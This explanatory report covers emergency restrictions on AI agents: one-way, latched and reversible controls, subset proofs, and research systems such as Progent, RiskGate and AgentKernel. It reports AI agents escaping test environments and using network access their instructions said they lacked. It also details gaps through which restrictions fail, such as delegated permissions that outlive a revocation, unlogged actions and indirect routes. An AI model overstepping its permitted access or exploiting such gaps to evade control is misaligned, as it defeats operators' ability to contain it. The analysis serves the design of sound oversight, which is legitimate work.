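# One-way and reversible restrictions in emergency controls for AI systems

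## What emergency restrictions do and what "one-way" means

An emergency restriction is a limit that an operator or a government places on an AI system at short notice because the system may be causing serious harm or may be about to. It can be narrow, such as blocking an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by using software tools) from sending payments, or it can shut the whole system down. Any such restriction raises the question of who should be able to lift it. If too many people can, an attacker, a manager under deadline or the AI system itself may lift it before the danger has passed. If nobody can, the operator permanently loses the system after a single false alarm.

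The question became pressing in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got out of their test environments and entered outside organizations' computer systems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on July 21, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed on July 30. Proposals for a legal "kill switch" came next, including the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) and a study that California's governor ordered in September, according to The Indian Express (2026). In October, Frazier and Lisa Klaassen (2026) wrote in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it was still unclear who would pull such a switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified.

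### Where a restriction acts

A restriction can act on the agent's permissions, on access to the service, or on the model's weights. This choice largely determines how easily someone can undo the restriction.

A permission is something the surrounding software lets the AI system do, such as sending a payment or opening a file. In a typical agent, the model writes a request to use a tool, and a separate program checks the request against a list before carrying it out. Removing a permission means deleting its entry from the list, and restoring it means putting the entry back. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a policy paper on keeping AI systems under human control, recommends that governments and companies start with permissions because deployers can already decide what a model may access. By contrast, it argues, nobody can yet say with confidence what a given model is able or inclined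 to do, or how far either would lead to a loss of control. The paper also advises reviewing every such measure at set intervals and whenever the risk changes, which presupposes that someone can loosen the measure again.

Restricting access to the service cuts off its users but leaves the agent's permissions unchanged. The operator may close one account, block a country or take the whole service offline. This can affect far more people than intended. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so the order amounted to a worldwide shutdown, as Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) recounts. Cutting off customers also does not restrict a model that its developer is running internally, as Anthropic was in the tests it reported in July.

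The weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and whoever holds a copy can run it. An operator can lock the weights away, retrain them to remove some ability, or delete them. After its July incident, OpenAI locked away the research model involved by deactivating and encrypting it and closing it to its own researchers. An encrypted model is useless without the key, but a keyholder can bring it back. Deletion removes that option only if no other copy survives, which is hard to guarantee because an operator can delete only the copies it controls. If it once published the weights for download, everyone who downloaded them still has the model.

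### Permission, capability and mode

A capability is something the model can do if permitted, such as finding flaws in software. Removing a permission leaves the capability intact.

Suppose a company runs an accounts agent that has permission to read invoices, draft payments, send payments, cancel pending payments and write the audit log (the record of what it has done). The company then removes the permission to send payments. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can still produce a valid payment instruction, but the software between the model and the bank now blocks it. Money can still leave the account if a colleague has left a bank password in a folder the agent can read, or if another program automatically pays whatever the agent drafts. How well the removal works therefore depends on how well the company knows the routes to the bank.

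The company might instead retrain the model until it can no longer fill in a payment instruction, but leave the permission on the list. When the company later installs a newer model in the same software, that model will have both the ability and the permission to make payments.

A model's permissions depend on what the software enforces, not on the model's instructions. In the cases Anthropic reported in July, its engineers had written in the prompt that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models therefore had permission to access the internet, and they used it.

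Writers in the field do not always distinguish capabilities from permissions. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), a framework for governing AI agents written at IBM, lists "access to patient records" among the capabilities of a hospital agent. In this report, that access counts as a permission because the hospital can withdraw it without changing the model.

A mode is a named operating state with a fixed set of permissions. Modes save time in an emergency, because the person on duty can pick one that colleagues have thought through beforehand instead of deciding about each permission under pressure. The accounts agent has four:

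| Permission | Normal | No new payments | Read-only | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Draft payments | yes | yes | no | no |
| Send payments | yes | no | no | no |
| Cancel pending payments | yes | yes | no | no |
| Write the audit log | yes | yes | yes | no |

In the "no new payments" mode, the agent can still draft payments, because no money moves until a clerk in the accounts department sends them. The clerk is the fallback, which is the person, simpler program or earlier model that takes over when a system is restricted. The agent also keeps its permission to cancel payments, so it can stop a suspicious one that is due to go out that night. In read-only mode it loses that permission too, and somebody else has to watch the queue. The name "read-only" is slightly loose, because the agent still adds entries to the audit log, which the company needs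 to check what the agent has been reading. A stopped agent has no permissions, and the surrounding software records the stop.

From normal to stopped, the modes contain five, four, two and zero permissions, and each set lies inside the one before it. This nesting gives "tighter" a definite meaning. A move from one mode to another is a tightening if it removes permissions and adds none. If read-only mode had included a permission that normal mode lacked, such as exporting the invoice archive for investigators, moving from normal to read-only would have tightened some restrictions and loosened another.

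### One-way, latched, reversible, irreversible

A one-way restriction is one that the control imposing it can tighten but never loosen. For example, the company might install a program that monitors the agent's payments. Of the twelve possible moves between the four modes, the program can make only the six that tighten restrictions, such as moving the agent from normal to any of the other three modes. It has no command for the six that loosen them. The finance director, who works from a different system, may still be able to make those moves.

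A latched restriction is a one-way restriction that stays in force until a reset, a separate and deliberate act by an authorized party. Suppose the monitor blocks new payments whenever the agent sends more than fifty in an hour. Without a latch, the block might end when the hourly count falls below fifty. Because the block itself makes the count fall, it would then lift with the fault still there. With a latch, the agent stays in "no new payments" even after the count drops to zero, until the finance director has investigated and resets it.

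A restriction is reversible if someone can lift it and return the system to its earlier mode. Latched restrictions are reversible, but only by reset. The self-lifting block on payments is also reversible, but it is not one-way, because the same control both tightens and loosens it. OpenAI's encryption of its research model is reversible as long as somebody has the key.

An irreversible restriction is one that nobody can undo at acceptable cost. The standard example is deleting every copy of a model's weights. The qualifier "at acceptable cost" is needed because a developer that still had its training data and code could train a similar model, but it would have to pay for the whole training run again and would not get exactly the same model back.

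A control is one-way if it can impose a restriction but cannot lift it. This is often confused with permanence, but someone else may still be able to lift the restriction. For example, the monitor's block on payments is one-way, yet the finance director can lift it in a minute. An action is irreversible if its effects on the world cannot be undone. An administrator's console that can both grant and withdraw permissions is not one-way, but if it also has a button that deletes the only copy of the weights, pressing that button is irreversible.

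The two properties also call for different evidence. An engineer can find out whether a control is one-way by checking which commands it accepts, which credentials it holds and what happens when it sends them. Finding out whether a restriction is irreversible requires a search for backups, stolen copies and people with keys. The answer can change even if the control doesn't, since encryption becomes irreversible if the key is lost. A deletion is reversible if someone forgot about a backup.

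The terms "one-way" and "reversible" don't cover a restriction's consequences. Even a fully reversible stop can do permanent damage if the fallback is poor. If suppliers go unpaid for a week while the accounts agent is restricted, a reset restores the agent's permissions but doesn't undo the harm from the late payments.

A one-way control therefore needs someone who may tighten it and someone who may reset it, and companies have published little about either role. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used AI developers' public safety frameworks and the relevant regulation to describe a generic developer, then checked whether the documents named anyone responsible for each control. The documents named who may expand a model's use before an audit is complete, but not who may reduce it or who has the power to pause or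 restrict. They note that companies may have internal owners for these decisions whom they do not disclose. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) promises clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it". That wording treats stopping and restarting as separate decisions, as a one-way control requires.

### The graduated ladder

Most emergencies do not call for the strongest available measure, and operators with only an on/off switch have a reason to hesitate. Khan and colleagues propose matching the response to the severity of the problem. From mildest to most severe, the operator can throttle individual tool calls to slow the agent, pause it temporarily, isolate it from sensitive resources, or, in critical cases, activate a "non-recoverable kill switch". They also propose separate monitoring programs, called guardian agents, that run alongside the main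 agent so that detection does not depend on its reports about itself.

The framework adds restricted modes much like those of the accounts agent. If a hospital agent tried to open the records of patients outside a clinician's list, it would drop into a mode where it could still summarize the charts it is authorized to see but could not make new queries or change data. The operator would quarantine the route the agent had tried to use until someone had checked that route.

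Khan and colleagues also want operators to commit in advance, for each intervention, to a maximum time for halting the agent, a probability that the halt works, and the conditions for recovery. For the hospital agent they suggest, as an illustration, halting an unauthorized attempt within 200 milliseconds at least 99.9% of the time. The paper describes a plan to test such controls on 50 to 100 scenarios but reports no results, so it is evidence of what engineers think a good design contains but doesn't yet show whether the design works.

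If the control is to be one-way, escalating it must not give the agent back any freedom. Throttling the accounts agent to five payments an hour limits how fast it can use its permissions but doesn't change them. Pausing the agent stops it entirely. An isolated agent may keep working with whatever resources remain, and the framework doesn't specify whether the pause stays in force when an operator moves from "pause" to "isolate". If the pause ends, the agent regains some freedom to act, even though the move was supposed to restrict it further. A one-way version would have to keep the earlier measures in force when adding a new one.

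The researchers and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety included the same ladder in their guidance on agents. They present it as an improvement on choosing only between letting an agent run and killing it. They place it under a principle they call interruptibility, which means that people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. Developers are to build the rungs outside the agent's reasoning process, and deployers decide how serious an anomaly must be to trigger each one. Whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs must undo the agent's effects where necessary. "Reverse" here means undoing what the agent did, such as recalling a payment, rather than lifting the restriction on the agent, a task that the guidance on interruptibility assigns to no one.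 The guidance shows that the ladder has wide support among specialists, but it adds no test of the ladder to the one that Khan and colleagues have planned.

The top rung of the ladder, the kill switch, is the least clear. "Non-recoverable" could mean that the running agent ends and its unfinished work is lost, but the company can still start a fresh copy from the same weights. The kill switch would then be a latched stop with some loss of data, and a company could reasonably let an automatic monitor trigger it. "Non-recoverable" could also mean that the weights are gone and nobody can ever start the agent again, in which case one false alarm would destroy the system. Khan and colleagues ask operators to agree on recovery conditions in advance, which fits the milder reading better, but an operator who adopts the ladder would have to decide which meaning applies before connecting anything to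 the switch.

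## Proofs that a restriction adds no permissions

An engineer can test whether a control is one-way by sending it commands, but only a proof covers every possible sequence of commands. For a simple control, the proof takes a few lines, and since 2025 several research groups have designed agent software to which this proof applies.

### The subset argument

A restriction adds no permissions if every permission the agent holds afterward is one it held before, written new ⊆ old. For the accounts agent, "no new payments" is the set {read, draft, cancel, log} and read-only is {read, log}, so read-only ⊆ "no new payments". The stopped mode is the empty set, which is a subset of every other set.

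Suppose the emergency control must follow one rule: it may replace the agent's current permission set only with a subset of that set. Let P₀ be the set before the emergency and Pₙ the set after n steps. Then Pₙ ⊆ P₀ for every n, which means that no sequence of steps can add a permission the agent lacked before the emergency. The proof is by induction. The claim holds for n = 0 because P₀ ⊆ P₀. If Pₖ ⊆ P₀, then Pₖ₊₁ ⊆ P₀ as well, because the rule guarantees that Pₖ₊₁ ⊆ Pₖ.

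The program must compare each requested set of permissions with the agent's current set. Suppose the monitor moves the accounts agent from normal permissions to "no new payments" on Monday and to read-only on Wednesday, then malfunctions on Thursday and requests "no new payments" again. The requested set is a subset of the normal permissions, so a program that compared requests with those would accept it, and the agent would get back its permissions to draft and cancel payments. The requested set is not a subset of the read-only permissions, so a program that follows the rule would refuse it.

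The rule also prohibits any mode that removes some permissions but adds another, such as a read-only mode that can export the invoice archive. The company would have to give the export permission to the investigators' own accounts instead.

Timing can also break the rule. If two monitors both read the agent's mode as normal, one may order "stopped" and the other may order "no new payments" a moment later. Each order tightens normal mode, but the second one restarts a stopped agent. The software can prevent this by checking and changing the permission set in one indivisible operation. Alternatively, each monitor can send removals ("take away sending") instead of naming a mode, since removals give the same result in any order.

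### Comparing policies that are too large to list

Permissions usually come with conditions. For example, "Send payments of up to €1,000 to approved suppliers" covers too many possible tool calls to list, so a program cannot compare two such permissions item by item. It can instead use an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a given set of logical and arithmetic conditions.

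*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts such a solver between an agent and its tools to stop indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool when the call's arguments meet certain conditions. Progent applies forbidding rules first and blocks any call that matches no rule. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ is a narrowing when A(P′) ⊆ A(P) and an expansion otherwise. The solver checks, tool by tool, whether P allows every call that P′ allows.

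Suppose the accounts agent's policy allows payments of up to €1,000 to approved suppliers, and an update would lower the limit to €500 but remove the requirement that the supplier be approved. The solver would find a counterexample, such as a €400 payment to an unknown account, and classify the update as an expansion despite the lower limit.

Progent then works as follows:

1. A language model reads the user's task and writes the initial policy.
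2. The agent proposes a tool call. Progent runs the call if the policy allows it and otherwise returns an error message, so that the agent can try something else.
3. A language model judges whether the policy may need an update. It sees the task and the call but not the tool's result, where an attacker may have planted text.
4. If an update seems necessary, the model writes one, this time with the result in view.
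5. The solver compares the two policies. A narrowing takes effect at once, and an expansion waits for approval. The agent then continues from step 2.

In Progent, the sets of allowed calls can only shrink between approvals, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. An attacker may fool the language model into proposing a broader policy, but the proposal has no effect until someone approves it. Progent was not designed for emergencies, but if its operator sets it to deny every expansion, each narrowing becomes a one-way restriction, which whoever can change that setting can still lift.

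The researchers measured how often attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with injected instructions:

| Treatment of proposed expansions | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No Progent | 39.9% |
| Initial policy stays fixed, no updates | 2.5% |
| Automatic approval of every expansion | 1.0% |
| Automatic denial of every expansion | slightly below 1.0% |
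| Review by a careful person | 0% |

The paper's main result is the fall from 39.9% to 1.0%, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark called ASB. In both sets of runs, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. This in effect switched off the tighten-only guarantee, so the results do not test it. The initial policy accounts for 37.4 of the 38.9 percentage points in the first fall, so starting the agent with few permissions mattered far more in this experiment than controlling how they changed later.

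The 0% in the last row depends on the reviewer never granting unrestricted permission to send money and always rejecting a malicious recipient. A tired reviewer would do worse, although the workload was small because only 6% of updates were expansions.

Progent also has a layer of fixed rules that apply to every task and override the rules the language model writes. A call that this layer forbids stays forbidden whatever the model proposes, so it is the natural place for an emergency restriction. Progent's algorithm does not guarantee the paper's stronger claim that the fixed rules and the task's rules together never allow more than the fixed rules alone. If the fixed rules neither allow nor forbid a call, the task's rules decide and may allow it. An operator who wants to block payments must therefore add a rule that forbids them, because deleting the rule that allows them may not be enough.

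### Thresholds that can only tighten

An emergency control may also act on the alarm levels that trigger a block on the agent. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) describes a monitoring system of this kind, RiskGate, which tracks, among other things, how far an agent's behavior has drifted from its usual pattern and whether it blocks some groups of customers more often than others. Under the paper's property P3, "monotonic restriction", no intervention may widen the range of behavior open to the agent.

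The Autopilot, the component that intervenes automatically, sets four thresholds: two for drift, one for unequal treatment and one for a kill switch. Lowering a threshold tightens the control, because less drift then triggers a block. From the current settings u, the Autopilot may choose STOP or any settings u′ in which no threshold is higher than in u, including u itself. It tightens the control when an overall health score falls below 0.3, when it forecasts a violation soon, or when a limit has already been crossed. If a threshold is at its lowest permitted value and the agent is at the edge of its safe range, the Autopilot chooses STOP.

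Marín and Chaudhary prove that the Autopilot always has a permitted move. The proof holds because STOP is always on the Autopilot's list. They call the theorem deliberately weak, and even a control that stopped the agent every morning would satisfy it. To show that an agent could keep working safely without reaching STOP, they would have to prove that tightening corrects the agent's behavior faster than the behavior drifts, which they leave as a hypothesis.

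The paper's Proposition 6.1 covers a single request that several stages examine in turn. Each stage can change the verdict from "allow" to "block", and none can change it back, so the final verdict is the logical AND of all the stages. The paper illustrates the value of combining checks with five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination, each just under a $5,000 limit above which a second person must approve. Every transfer passes when checked alone, but a separate check on the whole plan adds them up to $24,000 and blocks the fifth.

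The AND rule does not carry restrictions from one request to the next, because each request starts again with "allow". Only the tighten-only thresholds do. A separate learning component, however, picks drift thresholds from a menu of seven or eight values, and the paper describes it as a slow route to looser settings. The paper considers this compatible with P3 because the component learns from accumulated evidence and does not react to a single alarm. On a literal reading of P3, though, a component that can raise a threshold is not one-way, and the proof about the Autopilot does not cover it.

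The paper leaves other gaps to later work. It proves Proposition 6.1 only for stages that run one after another and gives an informal argument for systems that handle many requests at once. It does not cover stages that hang or settings that change halfway through a request. It also reports no measured detection rates, false alarms or delays. The $4,800 transfers are a worked example with assumed numbers.

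Marín and Chaudhary forbid automatic loosening because an attacker could exploit it. If thresholds rose again whenever the agent seemed to behave well, anyone who could influence its apparent behavior could get them raised. They add that wrongly blocking a payment is less serious than allowing fraud, since the payment can go out the next day but the stolen money may never be recovered. This argument is convincing for payments but weaker where delay does lasting damage. Marín and Chaudhary also call P3 the weakest in theory of their three main properties, because it rules out one known attack without limiting what other attacks could achieve.

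### Passing permissions from one agent to another

An agent can often start other agents and give them part of its work. Restricting the first agent does little if a second one holds permissions that the first never had. Attenuation prevents this by requiring that an agent pass on only permissions it holds.

In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) treats the acting party as a whole chain. For example, a finance director might delegate work to an accounts agent, which delegates to a helper that reads invoices. If K₀, K₁ and K₂ are the permissions recorded at each link, the rule requires K₂ ⊆ K₁ ⊆ K₀, and the helper may use only permissions that appear in all three. If a link tries to pass on more than it has, the software rejects the attempt as malformed, so no later rule can approve it. Permissions also expire, and a helper's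 copy cannot outlast the original. Anyone who needs a permission for longer must have it renewed, which leaves a record.

In a test of 5,000 randomly generated chains up to six links deep, Tallam's prototype computed the right set of permissions every time and rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on a permission that the sender lacked. Tallam describes this as testing and says the architecture's guarantees are "argued structurally, not formally proved". Because the prototype simulated the agents and their surroundings, the result shows that the code computes intersections correctly, but not how the design would perform with a real agent.

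An emergency restriction on one agent does not automatically reach the agents it has already started, because Tallam's chain records the permissions that each party held when it delegated the work and does not reflect later changes. If the accounts agent starts a payment helper at eleven o'clock and the monitor takes away the agent's own permission to send payments at noon, the helper's chain still contains that permission. The architecture has a command for narrowing a chain that is already in use, but somebody must apply it to the helper too, or wait for the permission to expire. Attenuation limits the permissions a new agent starts with, so a restriction that should also reach agents already at work needs a way to find them.

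*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system that issues each agent a signed identity card listing the maximum permissions it can ever have. Before issuing a card to a new agent, a trusted program checks that its permissions are a subset of those on the parent's card. Revoking the parent's card invalidates the cards of all its descendants at once. This stops any helper agents along with the parent, but it is a much blunter measure than taking one permission away from each agent.

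The cards also protect against an administrator's mistakes. In AgentKernel, a policy can forbid things within the card's limits but cannot grant anything beyond them, whereas in most systems a policy that is accidentally too generous takes effect. Zou and colleagues state AgentKernel's restriction as a property of the design but have not yet produced a machine-checked proof of it.

Add-ons from outside developers raise the same issue, because an agent that installs one may gain the add-on's abilities. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) states a theorem that an add-on can never obtain more authority than its declared permissions provide, either directly or through other things they give access to. The theorem applies to environments in which a program can use only what it has explicitly received, and it builds on a result that Maffeis, Mitchell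 and Taly proved for programming languages. Because the limit includes indirect access, an add-on that declares only a few permissions can still obtain broad authority.

### Checking effects instead of names

All these comparisons work on named permissions. An agent that may not "edit the test results" might still run a harmless-sounding script that edits them. *Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets an upper limit, called an authority ceiling, on effects such as writing to a certain kind of file, reading a secret or using the network. Before an action runs, a checker estimates everything the action could do, and a gate allows it only if all those effects lie under the ceiling.

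Their setting is an agent that keeps learning after deployment. Its memory and skills may change freely, but it has no write access to the ceiling, the checker or the gate. Their first theorem limits the probability that any action in a run of n checks exceeds the ceiling:

probability of a breach ≤ δ_A(n) + δ_impl + δ_hash

The first term is the probability that the checker underestimates an effect at least once in the run. The second covers ways around the gate, and the third covers a forged ceiling. The formula doesn't depend on what the agent has learned. A badly mistaken lesson may make the agent propose more actions that the gate refuses, but it can't raise the limit.

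The first term accounts for most of the limit, and it grows with the length of the run. If the checker made one such error in every 100,000 checks, the limit after 10,000 checks would be 10%. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not solved the hard problem, which is building a reliable checker for arbitrary commands and scripts. In their tests, a simple filter that looked for forbidden words let through 75% of 32 attacks, while a checker that followed each action as it ran let through none. Even if those 32 had been a random sample of everything an attacker might try, a result of zero would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 9%.

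A second theorem covers combinations of skills. Reading a secret may be acceptable, and so may sending data over the network, but an agent that does both can leak the secret. If each effect is under the ceiling, so are the two together, and the check misses the danger. The checker must therefore treat the flow of secret data to the network as a separate effect, which the ceiling can then exclude. With that addition, and if the checker judges each basic skill correctly, the agent can learn and combine any number of skills without exceeding its authority.

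The third theorem comes closest to a latched restriction. The agent's software can lower the ceiling by itself, but any other change needs the operator's cryptographic signature, including a change that removes one permission and adds another. Restoring the old ceiling after an emergency counts as raising it, so it also needs a signature. The operator signs the old and new ceilings together with a reason, the time and a single-use number, so that an attacker can't reuse an earlier approval.

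### Two older limits

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models access to a computer as a table. Each row is a user or program, each column is something it might use, and each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over that thing. Commands check whether certain rights are present and then add or delete rights, or create or destroy rows and columns. The paper proves that no algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether a given right could ever appear in a cell that lacked it.

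The proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine. Cells represent squares of the machine's tape, rights represent the symbols on it, and commands carry out the machine's steps. The simulation leaks the right exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that could always predict leaks could therefore always predict whether a program will halt, which Turing had shown to be impossible.

This result does not apply to an emergency control that can only remove permissions, because none of its commands enters a right. Each command leaves every cell the same or smaller, and a newly created row or column starts out empty. The subset argument then proves in a few lines that the control adds no permissions. The result also does not apply to small fixed systems. The accounts agent, for example, has five permissions and therefore only 32 possible sets, so a program can check them all. The difficulty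 returns when agents can create other agents and grant them rights without limit. Attenuation enters rights in new rows, so a right can spread to agents that lacked it, but no agent further down the chain can hold a right that the first party did not hold.

The other limit concerns what a control can achieve by halting an agent. Some monitors watch a program step by step and halt it when the next step would break a rule. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows that these monitors can enforce only rules that are broken at a definite moment and can't be repaired afterward. "Never send more than fifty payments an hour" meets this condition because the fifty-first payment breaks it. Such a monitor can't enforce "Pay every approved invoice eventually," because at any given moment the agent might still pay, and halting it would leave any outstanding invoices unpaid.

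A control that can also take actions, such as canceling a payment or calling a clerk, needs permissions of its own. A proof about only the agent's permissions doesn't cover them.

### What the proofs take for granted

Every one of these proofs assumes that all of the agent's actions pass through the check. Progent can run as a separate program between the agent and its tools, but then it can't check calls to tools built into the agent itself. AgentKernel's guarantees lapse if the agent has kept a password or some other direct route to files, and whoever deploys the system is responsible for making sure it hasn't. Tallam's design would ideally intervene at seven points, from the agent's first plan to the final record, but most current agent software reliably allows intervention at only one of them, just before a tool call.

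The proofs also assume that permissions mean what their names suggest. The accounts agent's permission to draft payments breaks this assumption if another program pays every draft automatically. Qin and colleagues address this problem, but their solution relies on the effect checker instead. Even a perfect checker would not catch every misuse of a permission the agent legitimately holds. Shi and colleagues, for instance, exclude attacks in which a seller tricks an agent into choosing one acceptable product over another. When either assumption fails, a restriction can pass the subset test and still leave the agent with more power than its operator intended.

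Finally, the proofs treat stopping as safe. Because the empty set is a subset of every set, the subset rule permits a full stop at any moment, whatever the agent is in the middle of doing. Moving the accounts agent to read-only mode, for instance, satisfies the rule even if it prevents the agent from cancelling a suspicious payment. Marín and Chaudhary's model ends at STOP, where people take over the system. That is reasonable if someone is on duty and the work can wait, but not if the agent is driving a car on a motorway.

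### The price of a control that cannot loosen

A control that can only remove permissions will eventually have none left to remove. The accounts agent stops after at most three tightenings. Suppose that each false alarm moves it one mode tighter, that the monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of days, and that nobody can reset it. Even if no real incident occurs, the agent has about a 71% chance of stopping within a year and about a 98% chance within two. A monitor with fewer false alarms would delay the stop, but could not prevent it as long as false alarms remained possible.

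Tightening can also make further alarms more likely. RiskGate measures how far an agent is from its drift limit as (threshold − drift) ÷ threshold. With a constant drift of 0.03, lowering the threshold from 0.085 to 0.05 cuts this margin from 0.65 to 0.40, and a threshold of 0.04 cuts it to 0.25, although the agent's behavior hasn't changed. Marín and Chaudhary note that their forecast doesn't distinguish such a fall from real deterioration. They accept this because the forecast errs toward caution, but one unnecessary tightening can therefore help cause another.

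Someone outside the control must therefore be able to loosen it. In RiskGate this is mainly the human operator, in Progent it is the approver, and in Governed Individuation it is the holder of the signing key. The subset argument doesn't cover a reset, because a reset adds permissions, but a similar argument can limit which permissions it adds. Suppose the company fixes a ceiling C, equal to the permissions of normal mode, that neither the monitor nor the finance director can change. The monitor may replace the current set of permissions only with a subset of that set, and a reset may replace it with any subset of C. By the same induction, the agent's permissions always stay within C. A careless or deceived finance director could then end the emergency too soon, but could not give the agent a permission it lacked before the emergency began.

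## How a restriction can still add power or leave a hidden mode

The subset argument proves that a restricted agent holds no permission it lacked before. In an emergency, an operator also wants the whole system to become less dangerous, including the people, programs and other agents around the restricted one. A restriction can pass the subset test and still fail to achieve this, because it may remove a permission that was preventing harm, give someone else more power, or leave open a way of acting that the documented modes don't include.

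### Permissions that prevent harm

Suppose the accounts agent has a €40,000 payment scheduled for midnight. The supplier's bank details changed that morning, and at 4 p.m. the monitor detects the change and moves the agent from normal to read-only mode. At 6 p.m. the supplier sends another invoice with the old account number. The agent reads the invoice and records the mismatch in the audit log, but it can no longer cancel the payment. Unless a clerk reads the log before midnight, the money goes to a thief. The agent could have canceled the payment in "no new payments" mode, which has two more permissions than read-only.

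Let H(P) be the expected harm when the agent holds the set of permissions P. The subset rule guarantees that P′ ⊆ P, but the operator was counting on H(P′) ≤ H(P), which follows only if no permission prevents harm. A hijacked agent could do harm by canceling the payroll, but canceling can also prevent harm. The company should therefore give a clerk or a small separate program the power to cancel before taking it from the agent.

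Removing the agent's permission to write the audit log can disable another restriction. Suppose the company finds errors in the log and takes away only that permission, so the agent can still send payments. The monitor is supposed to block new payments when the agent sends more than fifty in an hour, but it counts them from the log. Because new payments are no longer logged, the block never triggers. If the bank or the surrounding software recorded each payment instead, the count would stay correct.

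*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a software task that can go wrong in a similar way. An agent is allowed to select a new version of a program, record that someone has reviewed it, and route customers to it. Customers must never reach an unreviewed version. If an operator removes the permission to record reviews, the agent can still select a version and route customers to it without a review. A checker that also enforced the review rule would block the routing, which would be safe but would prevent the company from releasing anything. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) likewise warns that disabling verification in a group of agents can make the group less productive and more dangerous.

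A stop can also do damage if it comes halfway through a task. Linux can kill a single thread, one of several strands of work inside a program. Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)* warns that this is likely to leave the program in a "permanently inconsistent and possibly corrupt state". The accounts agent might stop after the bank accepts a payment but before marking the invoice as paid. After a reset, it would find the invoice marked unpaid and pay it again. The subset rule doesn't cover unfinished work, so someone has to compare the bank's records with the company's before the agent resumes.

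### When another program needs the missing permission

In June 2000, a flaw in Linux let ordinary users gain full control of a computer by taking a permission away from Sendmail, a program that delivers email. On Linux, the root account can do anything on the machine. Sendmail started with root's privileges even when an ordinary user launched it, because some of its work required them. It then gave them up by having the kernel, the core of the operating system, switch the program to the user's identity.

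Linux had by then divided root's power into separate permissions called "capabilities". One of these controlled changes of identity, and the flaw let users withhold it from programs they launched. Sendmail then started with the rest of root's privileges but without the one it needed to give them up permanently. According to Sendmail's advisory (2000), the kernel changed the program's current identity but left root as a saved identity that the program could return to. The kernel also reported success, so a program that checked only that report would not have detected the failure.

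The user had removed one permission from Sendmail and added none, which satisfies the subset rule. But a program may need a permission to reduce its own power, and Sendmail needed this one to give up root's privileges. Without it, Sendmail kept running with those privileges, and the user could exploit it to gain power. The subset rule doesn't prevent this because it covers only the restricted program.

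Kernel version 2.2.16 fixed the flaw, and Sendmail 8.10.2 added a test for it. After giving up root, Sendmail tried to become root again and refused to run if the attempt succeeded. The same test suits restrictions on AI agents because it checks whether the restriction works instead of relying on a success message.

The Sendmail case still worried Linux developers in 2012, as they prepared to let ordinary users install filters that block some of a program's requests to the kernel. Such a filter could have interfered with a privileged program just as the old flaw had. Lutomirski (2012), in *fs/exec*, explained that these attacks change something that persists when a program gains privileges, then target that program. His solution was a flag called no_new_privs, which prevents a program that has set it from gaining extra privileges by launching another program. Ordinary users must set the flag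 before installing a filter, so they can restrict only programs with no more power than they already had.

The flag is a one-way restriction. Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag* states that a program cannot unset it and that every program it then launches inherits it. Escaping the flag requires starting a new program from a parent that never set it. The restriction also breaks some harmless tools. The developer kees (2012), in *keeping your process unprivileged*, gave the example of ping, which checks whether another computer responds. At the time, ping relied on gaining a privilege when it started, which the flag prevented.

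The flag does not block every way of gaining power. A program that already has the necessary privileges can still change its identity, and programs can still pass each other access to open files. Lutomirski described the flag on its own as "at best a small reduction in attack surface". According to the Linux kernel documentation, the flag may also prevent security modules from tightening a program's restrictions at launch, so an administrator who sets it on every service could weaken other defenses. Combining two controls that can each only tighten restrictions may therefore give less protection than using one of them alone.

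AI agents could have the Sendmail problem too. Suppose a payment helper starts each job with a broad bank credential and exchanges it for a narrower one. If a monitor takes away its permission to exchange credentials, the helper keeps the broad one. The program that launches the helper should make the exchange beforehand, so that the helper never holds the broad credential.

Other services may also depend on the restricted system. If the company's fraud filter runs on the same model as the accounts agent, taking the model offline turns off the filter. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* notes that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services that rely on it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) criticizes switches that disable a whole chip, partly because they would interrupt other work on the same system. It proposes hardware that can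 slow AI work by degrees.

### Actions that are harmless only on their own

Each of the accounts agent's modes is a flat list that allows or forbids each action regardless of what the agent has done before. Zhu and Wang prove that no such list can forbid the sequence "a, then b" while allowing a and b individually.

Suppose a policy permits exactly three histories: the agent does nothing, it does only a, or it does only b. A flat list of allowed actions cannot enforce this policy. Each action is acceptable on its own, so both are on the list. When the agent requests b, the checker uses only the request and the list, which are the same whether or not the agent has already done a, so it must give the same answer in both cases. If it approves b, the agent can do a and then b, which the policy forbids. If it refuses, it blocks b even when the agent has not done a and the policy permits b.

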